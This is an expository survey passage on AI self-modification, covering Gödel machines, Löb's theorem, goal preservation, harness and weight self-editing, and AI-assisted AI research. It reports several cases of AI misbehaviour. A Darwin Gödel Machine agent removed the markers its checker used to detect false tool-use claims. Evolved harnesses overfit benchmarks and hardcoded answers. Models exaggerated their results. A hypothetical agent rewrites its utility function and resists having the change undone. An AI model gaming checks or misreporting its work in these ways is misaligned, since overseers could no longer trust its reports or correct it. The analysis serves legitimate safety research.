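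None of these experiments tested whether a model can change its own method. In the closest one, Lindsey told Claude models to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence. The models' activations represented aquariums more strongly than when the models were told not to think about them. In Opus 4.1, this difference disappeared by the final layer, so it did not affect the output. This is a limited form of control over temporary activations, and it did not change the weights that determine how the model reasons.

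## Whether a reasoner can justify changing itself

A logical inductor never replaces its own algorithm, no matter how slow that algorithm is, and a language model's weights change only when someone trains it. To change its own method for good reasons, a reasoner would have to assess both its present method and a proposed replacement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that could assess both and then rewrite any part of itself, provided it first proved that the change was worthwhile.

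### The Gödel machine

The machine runs two programs side by side. One is a problem solver, which can use any ordinary method of choosing actions. The other searches for proofs about the whole machine, including the proof searcher itself. The machine tries to maximise its utility, which Schmidhuber usually defines as the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life at time $T$:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau) \;\Big|\; s, Env\Big]$$

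Here $s$ is the entire content of the machine's memory, $Env$ is the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $\mu$ gives the probabilities of the environment's responses. The machine may not know $\mu$.

The proof searcher starts from axioms about the hardware, the costs and rewards of actions, the environment, arithmetic and probability. Further axioms state the utility function and the machine's own initial program. Including the program does not cause an infinite regress, for the same reason that a program can print its own source code. The search then works as follows:

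1. The searcher generates "proof techniques", small programs that write proofs and can also propose a rewrite of the machine.
2. It divides its time among them according to a prior probability that favours short ones. In phase $i$ it runs each technique $w$ with probability $P(w) \geq 2^{-i}$ for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps. A technique with probability 1/8 therefore gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and four in phase 5.
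3. A technique can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, a valid consequence of earlier lines, or a fact read from the machine's memory.
4. If a proof ends in a "target theorem", the machine carries out the proposed rewrite.

A target theorem compares two versions of the machine's state at a stated time, which differ in a single bit that triggers the rewrite:

$$u(s_{\text{switch}}, Env) > u(s_{\text{stay}}, Env)$$

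### In what sense the rewrites are optimal

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal", in the sense that making it is better than waiting for another rewrite. A machine that stays as it is will go on searching and will adopt any better rewrite it finds later, so a proof that switching is better than staying already takes those later rewrites into account.

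The theorem is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial proof searcher. It does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, or that the result will be the best possible program. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also need to be true. The machine could prove that a harmful rewrite was useful if its axioms gave a consistent but false description of a robot's motor. The machine also ignores any improvement whose value it cannot prove, even with unlimited computing power.

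A Gödel machine could only partly escape the problem of fixed assumptions. It could start with a Bayesian problem solver and later discard it, including its prior. But it would judge the replacement by its existing axioms. If one of these was that coin flips are independent, it would conclude that looking for an alternating pattern was a waste of time.

Schmidhuber calls the machine "conscious" or "self-aware" in the sense that it can inspect and change all of its own behaviour. The claim to self-awareness has some substance, because one instruction turns the current content of part of the machine's memory into a theorem, such as "bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555". The machine therefore has explicit, accurate statements about its own states, which it can use to evaluate its own method, including the method of evaluation. Meta-AQUA, by contrast, could not revise its procedure for assigning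 blame.

Even so, the machine cannot read everything directly. The pointer to the current instruction changes while the machine is reading it, although the machine can sometimes work out the pointer's value from the program. A rewrite also cannot alter parts of memory reserved for the hardware, such as the clock. None of this shows that the machine would have experiences.

### Why no practical version exists

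Some target theorems have short proofs. Schmidhuber imagines a machine whose problem solver begins with a very long set-up phase that yields no reward. In the machine's world, the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly. If the axioms include this fact, the machine can easily prove that it should abandon the set-up and start pressing the lever.

Most real situations are much harder because nobody knows how to write axioms that describe a place such as a household or a laboratory accurately enough to prove which of two programs will get more reward there. The proof must also cover everything the rewritten machine will ever do, including its later rewrites. Better theorem provers would speed up the search for a proof, but they would not supply true axioms. Schmidhuber ends by asking which theorems a designer should add to make a machine practical. The later Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests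 instead of proofs.

### Löb's theorem

A further obstacle would remain even if the axioms were perfect. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) illustrates it with a machine that may perform an action only after verifying some statement $A$. The machine builds an assistant that uses the same axioms and rules, and the assistant reports that it has proved $A$. The machine now knows that $A$ is provable, but it cannot infer that $A$ is true. It has to check the assistant's proof line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

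The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. Write $\Box A$ for "$A$ is provable in this system" and $\vdash$ for "the system proves". Then

$$\text{if } \vdash \Box A \rightarrow A, \text{ then } \vdash A$$

In words, a system can prove "if $A$ is provable, then $A$ is true" only when it can prove $A$ itself. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the proof line by line. In outline:

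1. Suppose the system proves $\Box A \rightarrow A$.
2. By the usual methods of self-reference, construct a statement $\psi$ that is equivalent to $\Box\psi \rightarrow A$, or "if this statement is provable, then $A$".
3. If $\psi$ is provable, so is $\Box\psi \rightarrow A$. The system can also prove that it has a proof of $\psi$, which gives $\Box\psi$. Putting the two together yields a proof of $A$. The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box A$.
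4. Combining this with the first step gives $\Box\psi \rightarrow A$.
5. But that is equivalent to $\psi$, so the system has proved $\psi$, and therefore also $\Box\psi$.
6. From $\Box\psi$ and $\Box\psi \rightarrow A$, the system proves $A$.

If $A$ is a falsehood such as $0 = 1$, then $\Box A \rightarrow A$ amounts to "this system is consistent". A system that proved this would also prove $0 = 1$. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, is therefore a special case of Löb's theorem.

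### Trusting a successor

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is at least as good as some safe default. It is considering whether to replace itself with a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It cannot predict exactly what the successor will do, so it needs a general assurance. If $\varphi(a)$ stands for "action $a$ is at least as good as the default", the agent must prove, for every action $a$,

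$$\Box\varphi(a) \rightarrow \varphi(a)$$

Let $\varphi(a)$ mean that action $a$ is at least as good as the default. By Löb's theorem, a reasoner that can prove its own proofs of $\varphi(a)$ are reliable can also prove $\varphi(a)$ itself, for any action, however foolish. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the default would then be the worst possible policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle.

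An agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker logic. Let $T_0$ be a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and form each $T_{n+1}$ by adding to $T_n$ the axiom that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that reasons in $T_7$ can trust a successor that reasons in $T_6$, which can trust one that reasons in $T_5$. After seven rewrites, the agent reasons in $T_0$ and can't justify another rewrite this way.

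Gödel machines face the same obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares observe that a Gödel machine cannot prove its own axioms consistent, and that it keeps those axioms if it declines a rewrite. If the axioms were inconsistent, the machine could later "prove" anything, and might by luck adopt the best possible policy. Because the machine cannot rule this out, they argue, it cannot prove that any action is strictly better than staying as it is.

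That seems too sweeping, because the obstacle doesn't apply to Schmidhuber's lever example. Pressing the lever is the best that any program could do, and every delay loses reward, so the proof doesn't depend on what the unmodified machine might do later. The obstacle blocks the most natural justification for trusting a successor, but some rewrites can be justified another way.

The Löbian obstacle also prevents a serious mistake. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button but does not care when. At each step it can press the button, or wait and face the same choice again. If it trusts its own later reasoning completely, it can argue that at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it eventually. Either way the button gets pressed, so it can wait. The same argument works at every step, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares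 call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that cannot prove its own reasoning sound cannot complete the argument, so it presses the button. Any way around the Löbian obstacle must therefore let an agent trust good successors without also letting it delay forever.

### Ways around the obstacle

One approach is for an agent to trust its successors only about certain kinds of statement. Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of sound theories in which an agent using one theory can trust the next about claims of the form "at every time step, X holds", where a computer could check X at each step. "The AI never destroys the world" could be such a claim if the environment is computable. An agent can move along this sequence forever, so the number of rewrites is no longer limited. Under suitable assumptions, claims about discounted utility, which gives less weight to later rewards, can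 also take this form. But the agent can't extend this trust to every claim its successor proves.

Weaver proposes that agents reason about which statements are *assertible*, meaning that asserting them is perfectly justified. In this logic, $A$ implies "$A$ is assertible", but "$A$ is assertible" does not imply $A$. Weaver constructs a system that proves, in a single statement, that all its theorems are assertible. If a designer also lets the machine act whenever the required statement is assertible, the assistant's report is enough for the machine to act.

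A simpler rule, "act if $A$ is provable", would also solve that case. But a machine might prove only that either $A$ is true or $A$ is provable, without knowing which. It would then have proved neither one, so it could not act, even though either should permit the action. In Weaver's logic, each implies that $A$ is assertible, so the machine can act.

This approach has several drawbacks. The machine must use intuitionistic logic, in which it cannot assume that a statement is either assertible or not. It cannot in general infer that a statement is true because it is assertible, so it acts on something weaker than the truth of its conclusions. If the successor may take actions of its own, Weaver also needs an endless decreasing sequence of numbers $\kappa_1, \kappa_2, \dots$. Agent $i$ must show that its action will make success assertible $\kappa_i$ times over ("it is assertible that it is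 assertible that ..."). Since ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease forever, these numbers have no definite values. Weaver suggests thinking of $\kappa_1$ as some unspecified, very large number, and admits that the system is nonstandard. Letting the successor think but not act avoids the need for this sequence, but restricts what a self-modifying machine may rewrite.

Another approach replaces proof with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues described a way to assign probabilities to statements, including statements about those same probabilities. If the probability of $\varphi$ lies strictly between $a$ and $b$, the reasoner is certain that it does:

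$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{“}a < P(\varphi) < b\text{”}) = 1$$

The reasoner can therefore know its probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly, which prevents contradictions like those in the liar paradox. However, according to Fallenstein and Soares, the procrastination paradox returns in almost the same form. A later result shows that logical inductors trust their own beliefs, but it does not by itself settle when an agent should hand over its decisions.

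Demski, Hsia and Rapoport are more hopeful about probabilistic reasoning in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem is an obstacle for agents that demand proof but not for agents that reason probabilistically. They also sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties from one version to the next. It is therefore easier to avoid the obstacle of Löb's theorem than to show that a particular probabilistic agent's trust is justified.

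Ahrenbach's solution changes what it means for an agent to know or believe something. In standard logics of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, and an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it (positive introspection). If the agent can also consider self-referential statements, the proof of Löb's theorem still works with "known" in place of "provable", so the agent knows every statement, including contradictions. Standard logics of belief fail in a similar way.

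Ahrenbach therefore drops positive introspection. In the resulting "Löb-safe" logic, an agent believes a claim only if its beliefs leave open the possibility that it knows the claim. This is a serious drawback for a theory of self-knowledge, because the agent can know or believe something without being aware that it does.

Even this is not enough for knowledge. Consider the statement "The agent does not know this statement." If the agent knew it, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know it, which proves the statement. But Ahrenbach's logic keeps the standard rule that an agent knows whatever the logic proves, so the agent does know it, a contradiction. This is the knower paradox, and it arises without positive introspection. Ahrenbach's belief rules avoid it because beliefs can be false, but the knowledge rules need a further restriction, either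 on self-reference or on what the agent automatically knows.

### Whether anyone could certify self-modification in general

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify a system capable of open-ended self-modification. The argument rests on Rice's theorem of 1953, which applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

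Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule $\Phi$ that turns each program into its next version, and asks whether an algorithm could recognise the programs that keep their safety status under $\Phi$. If $\Phi$ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and meets some technical conditions, Rice's theorem implies that no such algorithm exists. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a lasting safety certificate is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general.

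The theorem holds, but this conclusion does not follow from it. Suppose a program is "safe" if it answers every question with a number and never answers 10, and suppose each modification doubles all of its answers. A program that always answers 5 is safe, but its next version always answers 10. The theorem therefore applies, and no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether doubling will preserve its status. But consider a program that always answers 3. Its later versions answer 6, 12, 24 and so on. These numbers are all multiples of 3 and 10 is not, so this short proof shows that every version is safe, even though the program never stops changing.

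A property that is undecidable over all programs can still be proved for particular ones. Programmers have continued to prove particular programs correct since 1953, often by writing them so that a proof is possible. A self-modifying system could likewise make only changes that come with proofs, as a Gödel machine does. Such a system would have to reject some harmless changes, as Schmidhuber accepts.

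Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that limiting the permitted changes can take a system outside the theorem, and that requiring a proof with each change keeps the checking fast. Both restrictions sacrifice some capacity for improvement, which the paper treats as a loss of generality. But the doubling program shows that a system can keep changing and still have a proof, so how much is lost depends on which changes a system needs.

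A related result is more relevant to systems that people check only by testing. For any growing list of tests, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of versions that each pass every test so far and fail on the next input, so passing every test proves nothing about untested inputs. The construction assumes the checker sees only the answers, since a checker who could read the program would find a table of correct answers followed by an instruction to answer everything else wrongly.

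### Whether an agent would want to change

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent system that can change itself would normally avoid changing its goal, because its present goal is more likely to be achieved if its future versions still pursue it. Similarly, a person who wants to protect a forest has a reason to refuse a treatment that would make them indifferent to trees.

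In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) tested this argument mathematically. In their model, each action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that chooses the agent's next policy or utility function. They illustrate the danger with a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. The agent can type a command instead of a move and set its utility function to return 1 whatever happens. Once it does, it has no reason to play chess, but it does have a reason to stop anyone from undoing the change.

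Whether the agent would type the command depends on how it calculates the value of an action. The safe calculation, which Everitt and colleagues call realistic, has the form

$$Q_t(h, a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_t(h') + \gamma\, V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\,\big]$$

Here $h$ is the history so far and $h'$ is the history after action $a$ and the environment's response. The agent judges the whole future by its current utility function $u_t$. $V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}$ is the value, according to $u_t$, of the policy the agent will follow after the modification, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts later utility. A hedonistic agent judges each later moment by the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its policy will stay the same.

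A hypothetical gardening robot's daily utility is the share of its plants that are healthy, which averages 0.6. Someone offers it a pill, a small program that would change its goal so that every day had a utility of 1, even if all the plants were dead. The robot would then stop gardening, and we assume for simplicity that the plants would die at once. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a constant daily utility of $x$ from tomorrow onwards is worth $x + 0.9x + 0.81x + \dots = 10x$.

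| Type of agent | Value of refusing | Value of taking the pill | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Takes it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Refuses |

The hedonistic robot counts the perfect scores it will award itself after taking the pill. The ignorant robot cares about the plants but expects to keep watering them after it has lost interest in them, so it might take the pill for a trivial reason, such as saving a moment's effort. Only the realistic robot both cares about the plants and foresees that they would die if it took the pill.

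Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. Omohundro's argument therefore holds for such "realistic" agents, but not necessarily for every intelligent agent. A Gödel machine meets both conditions by design, because it can change its utility function only after proving that the change is better according to the old one.

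"Harmless" here means that self-modification does not make the agent worse at its original goal. If the designers chose a bad goal, the agent has the same motive to keep it. The model also assumes that the environment does not react to the modification itself. An agent that others could inspect might gain from changing its goal if they rewarded it for doing so.

### Agents that make small mistakes

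The result of Everitt and colleagues applies to agents that always choose the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that it fails for agents that choose almost the best action. They define an $\varepsilon$-optimiser as an agent whose choice costs at most $\varepsilon$ in expected discounted utility. If such an agent can modify itself, then by time step $t$ the expected loss from that point on can be as large as

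$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

and some agents come within a factor of $\gamma$ of this limit. The second term is the most utility that any agent could obtain, so an agent that reaches it has lost everything.

The cause is discounting. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ to the agent at the first step, so tolerating a small error at the first step can permit a large loss later. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss can reach about 0.1 after 22 further steps, about 1 after 44, and the maximum of 10 after 66.

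The gardening robot could fall into this trap even if it was realistic. The loss from taking the pill now would be 6. If the robot instead modified itself to take the pill in 61 days, the loss discounted to today would be $6 \times 0.9^{61}$, or slightly less than 0.01. A robot that makes errors of up to 0.01 might accept this modification. A robot that could not modify itself would decide on the sixty-first day, when the loss would be 6, far too large an error.

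Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous in this respect. An agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, model of the world or discount rate does not get worse over time, because it keeps making the best choices according to its nearly correct knowledge. For example, if the robot's utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step, the total loss is at most $2 \times 0.01/(1 - 0.9) = 0.2$, with or without self-modification.

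These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would decline so quickly. They also assume that no person corrects the agent. The decline would not need fixing if the designers cared as little about the distant future as the discounting implies, but designers often use discounting only because it makes the calculations manageable.

All real agents optimise imperfectly, so the guarantee for perfect agents does not automatically apply to them. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent aware of its own imperfection would be more reluctant to modify itself. They note that in their model such awareness would not necessarily help, because the agent's reasoning about its own errors would be subject to the same errors.

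## How far AI systems modify themselves, and whether later ones will go further

Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, and existing self-modifying systems mostly rely on tests instead of proofs. They make a change, run the changed version on sample problems, and use the scores to decide which version to build on. Some change only their notes, some rewrite the code around a language model, and a few alter the model's weights.

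### Notes and instructions

An AI agent usually consists of a language model and a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. Text is the easiest part to change. In Reflexion, an early example, an agent that fails a task writes a criticism of its attempt and reads it before trying again. Other agents build a library of reusable skills. In both cases the model's weights stay the same.

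Such changes can raise scores a great deal, but Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, show that much of the gain may be illusory. Suppose that changes to a harness raise its score from $S_0$ to $S_1$. Ding and colleagues give the original harness as much computation as the new one uses, and call its score $S_{\text{scale}}$. They also remove from the new harness any tricks that exploit quirks of the benchmark, and call the resulting score $S_{\text{neutral}}$. The gain then splits into three parts:

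$$S_1 - S_0 = \underbrace{(S_1 - S_{\text{neutral}})}_{\text{overfitting}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{scale}} - S_0)}_{\text{extra computation}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{neutral}} - S_{\text{scale}})}_{\text{remainder}}$$

The remainder is an upper limit on real improvement, because some tricks may escape notice.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 edited a document of advice for a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. The smaller model's score on LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark, rose by 45.7 points, but overfitting accounted for 88 per cent of the rise. In another test, Opus 4.8 revised its own prompts, tools, skills and memory. It gained 48.6 points on LiveMath, all through overfitting, and nothing on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. One shortcut several methods found on LiveMath was that the same answer option kept being correct.

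### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent can go further by rewriting the program that runs it. *Dalek* (2026) describes an early example called STOP, in which a program for improving other programs is given its own code as input. Average performance rose over successive rounds when GPT-4 did the rewriting, and fell when weaker models did it.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea to an agent that solves programming tasks. Like evolution, their system keeps many variants alive at once. Each round has four steps:

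1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and writes the feature into its own code.
3. The system tests the resulting agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks in the experiment, up from 20 per cent. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes were ones a programmer might make. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, while later ones could view selected lines and replace a single phrase. Some also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

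Both the self-reference and the archive contributed to the gains. When the original agent did all the rewriting, progress soon tapered off. When each new agent simply replaced the last, one bad change made later improvements harder. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two that scored worse than their own parents, which a rule of keeping only improvements would have discarded. The gains also carried over to another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the best agent solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks and the original agent 19 per cent.

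The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change its language model, its benchmark, its archive or its rule for choosing parents. It can raise its score without improving. In a side experiment, the researchers rewarded agents that stopped falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program needed to detect such claims.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their descendants perform. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task.

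The Darwin Gödel Machine decides what to change in each parent using a fixed procedure that people wrote for coding. This works because self-modification is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at changing itself. Improvement at an unrelated task, such as writing poetry, would not have this effect. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes another successor that addresses this limitation by putting the procedure inside the program that the agent can edit. This meets the test that *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) proposes for recursive self-improvement, which is whether a change that the system keeps affects how it produces the next one.

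Hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine at coding. Their accuracy at predicting which papers a conference had accepted rose from zero to 71 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for a human-designed reviewing program. The first agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. The agents also gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track their performance, and these improvements helped in a new subject, grading mathematics solutions. But a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to each subject did nearly as well, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers kept the language model and the tests fixed, and say they have not shown improvement that speeds itself up.

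### Whether the gains last

Ding and colleagues found significant gains in 21 of the 25 combinations of model, benchmark and method they examined. On average, overfitting explained 54 per cent of the gain and extra computation 14 per cent. In an extreme case, the harness for a very small model grew from 66 to 503 lines and solved all of a set of simulated household tasks without ever calling the model. It had become an ordinary program with facts about the benchmark written into it. On SWE-bench, most of the gains did not come from overfitting or extra computation, but two of the evolved harnesses still did worse than the originals on new tasks.

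Rewriting the harness may also help less than retrying the task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 89 command-line tasks, with the same budget for each. Three models solved an average of 67.6 per cent of the tasks with the original harness and 69.7 per cent after rewriting it. Making five independent attempts and using the benchmark's tests to pick one that worked raised the average to 82 per cent. When no tests were available and the model had to choose among its own attempts, retrying still did better, solving 72.3 per cent of the tasks compared with 67.4 per cent for rewriting the harness.

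Rewriting did help with the long, unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, where it improved results by 80 per cent over repeated refinement with a fixed harness. Wang and colleagues suggest that such games suit rewriting because they are difficult, require adaptation and give detailed feedback. More computation also helped in *Evo-Bench* (2026), where two models kept producing better harnesses as their time limit rose from 24 to 48 hours.

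### Agents that change their own weights

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Adam Zweiger and colleagues, introduced SEAL, a method that lets a model influence its own weights. Given a passage of text, the model writes training material, such as a list of facts that follow from the passage. An ordinary training algorithm then adjusts the weights, and the updated model answers questions without seeing the passage. Further training rewards the model for writing material that leads to better answers. In the main experiment, accuracy reached 47 per cent, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone.

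SEAL's training algorithm and source of reward stay fixed. When a model learned many passages one after another, it increasingly forgot the earlier ones. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) addresses this forgetting by training a model to choose where in its network to make each update, with a reward based on both learning and forgetting. Zhang and Li (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Editing* that SEAL also discards the adapted weights after each episode, so the improved model does not make the next change.

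Zhang and Li's own system has no training algorithm at all. The model answers 500 mathematics problems, inspects its own activity, and writes a program that changes its weights. In a typical edit, it compares a layer's average activity on problems it got wrong with that on problems it got right, and weakens whatever distinguishes the two:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{wrong}} - \bar{a}_{\text{right}}}{\lVert \bar{a}_{\text{wrong}} - \bar{a}_{\text{right}} \rVert} \qquad W' = W - \alpha\, d\, d^{\top} W$$

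Here $W$ is a matrix of weights that contributes to the layer's output, $d$ is the direction in which the two averages differ, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. If the output has only two components and $d$ points along the first, then with $\alpha = 0.5$ an output of (4, 3) becomes (2, 3).

In each round, eight separate sessions proposed edits, and Zhang and Li kept the best one if it beat the current model on 500 hidden problems. Over five rounds, accuracy on those problems rose from 73.95 to 76.45 per cent, with no gain in the last round. On another 500 problems not used for selection, accuracy rose from 76.3 to 77.75 per cent. Some of the gains may be luck, since the third round's 0.1 points amounts to two more correct answers out of 2,000. The instructions suggested comparing right and wrong answers, so the model did not invent the method.

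Fan, He and colleagues (2026) obtained a larger gain in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave Qwen3.5 models of four sizes access to their own weights and let them test their edits, but blocked the usual training algorithms. The largest model, with 27 billion weights, improved its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 points. It had sometimes got stuck and run out of space before answering, on one problem repeating a single sentence 549 times, and its edits addressed this fault.

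The smallest model made no edit, the next withdrew edits that had broken it, and the third submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. Even the largest model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another.

### Self-modification without introspection

None of these systems needs an explanation of how it thinks. In the same way, a person could improve their memory by trying ten techniques and keeping the one that gave the best test results, without knowing why it worked.

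Fan and colleagues' largest model comes closest to introspection, because it can use a software tool to read its own internal activity while deciding what to edit. But this isn't privileged access, since another model with the same tool could read the same numbers. Fan's model also kept only the edits that its tests supported.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system can choose changes without test scores. The system, ELITE, writes seven variants of an agent, each with a different improvement. It then reads the code to see which improvements work together, overlap or conflict, and combines a compatible set into one successor. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by agents that all used the same language model.

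| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

The two Gödel machines used scores on SWE-bench Pro to guide their changes, and their gains barely extended beyond that benchmark. ELITE used no scores and improved on all three benchmarks, which suggests that judging changes by reading the code can reduce overfitting. ELITE still needs basic checks that each new program runs. Without them, its score on SWE-bench Pro ended at 59.4 per cent, slightly below where it began.

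ELITE reads the code that directs it and reasons about the code's faults, so it can to some extent judge its own method. Programmers call this reflection. It requires no privileged access, because an outside programmer could read the same files.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that lasting self-improvement may nevertheless require introspection, which they define as the ability to simulate and evaluate one's own operation. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's observation that machines below a certain level of complexity build machines simpler than themselves. They suspect that self-improvement has a similar threshold and that current models are below it. For example, models that revise their own answers soon stop improving, and without outside feedback they often get worse.

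Poor feedback could equally explain these failures. The three also admit that their formal results do not show which side of the threshold current models are on. The Darwin Gödel Machine may already have some introspection in their sense, though not in the sense of privileged access, because it runs a copy of itself on test problems and so arguably simulates and evaluates its own operation.

In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) argues that self-modification can never be total, because whatever makes a change must stay the same while making it. A program could still change all of its parts in turn, since one half could rewrite the other, which could then rewrite the first. But designers have a practical reason to keep a system's tests fixed, because a system that could edit them could get a perfect score by making them easier.

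### AI that helps build its successors

AI companies make much larger changes when they train new models, and AI now does part of that work. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the difference. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence, saying it could help other developers speed up.

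Google DeepMind gave a different account in October 2026, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's measure of model capability was still rising at a steady rate, and people had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to computing power and investment. Yet in late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The situation may have changed between October and November, but his remark in an interview is weaker evidence than the trend the company measured.

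Writing code is also different from having new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2 per cent, and both exaggerated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their results do not show whether they could have invented it. AI may therefore speed up research considerably by writing and running experiments while people still supply most of the new methods.

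When a company uses AI in this way, the company and its models together modify themselves, but no single model rewrites itself. A model that helps to write training code does not change as a result. The company trains another network, perhaps with a different design. People decide which ideas to pursue, how to divide up the computers, and whether the new model is good enough to use. The old model does not need to know its own weights and may be unable to alter any of them.

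The people in this loop limit its speed. Suppose they do a tenth of the work at their usual pace, while AI does the rest ten times as fast as people could. The work then takes $0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19$ of the original time, so it gets done about five times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only ten times faster. A single system that proposed, tested and adopted its own changes could avoid this delay, but no person would be there to notice if it was improving at the wrong thing.

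### The argument from editable software

The case for expecting AGI to go further starts from a difference between computers and brains:

1. An AGI would be software, which a program can read, copy, edit and test.
2. AI research is a task that AI can learn.
3. An AGI that had learned it could therefore improve itself.

The first premise combines four claims, and each has limits. A model that can read its own weights may not understand them. Fan and colleagues' smaller models had full access to their weights and still broke themselves. Access also depends on permission, since a company can run a model without letting it open its weights file.

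*Copying* is the least doubtful of the four. A program can experiment on a copy and keep the original, which nobody can do with a brain. But running many copies is expensive, and a single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

Small edits take little computation, but a major change to a network's design usually means training it again. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left the training of new models out of the Darwin Gödel Machine partly because it takes so much computation. A system with complete control over its own files might still lack the computing power to make the most useful changes.

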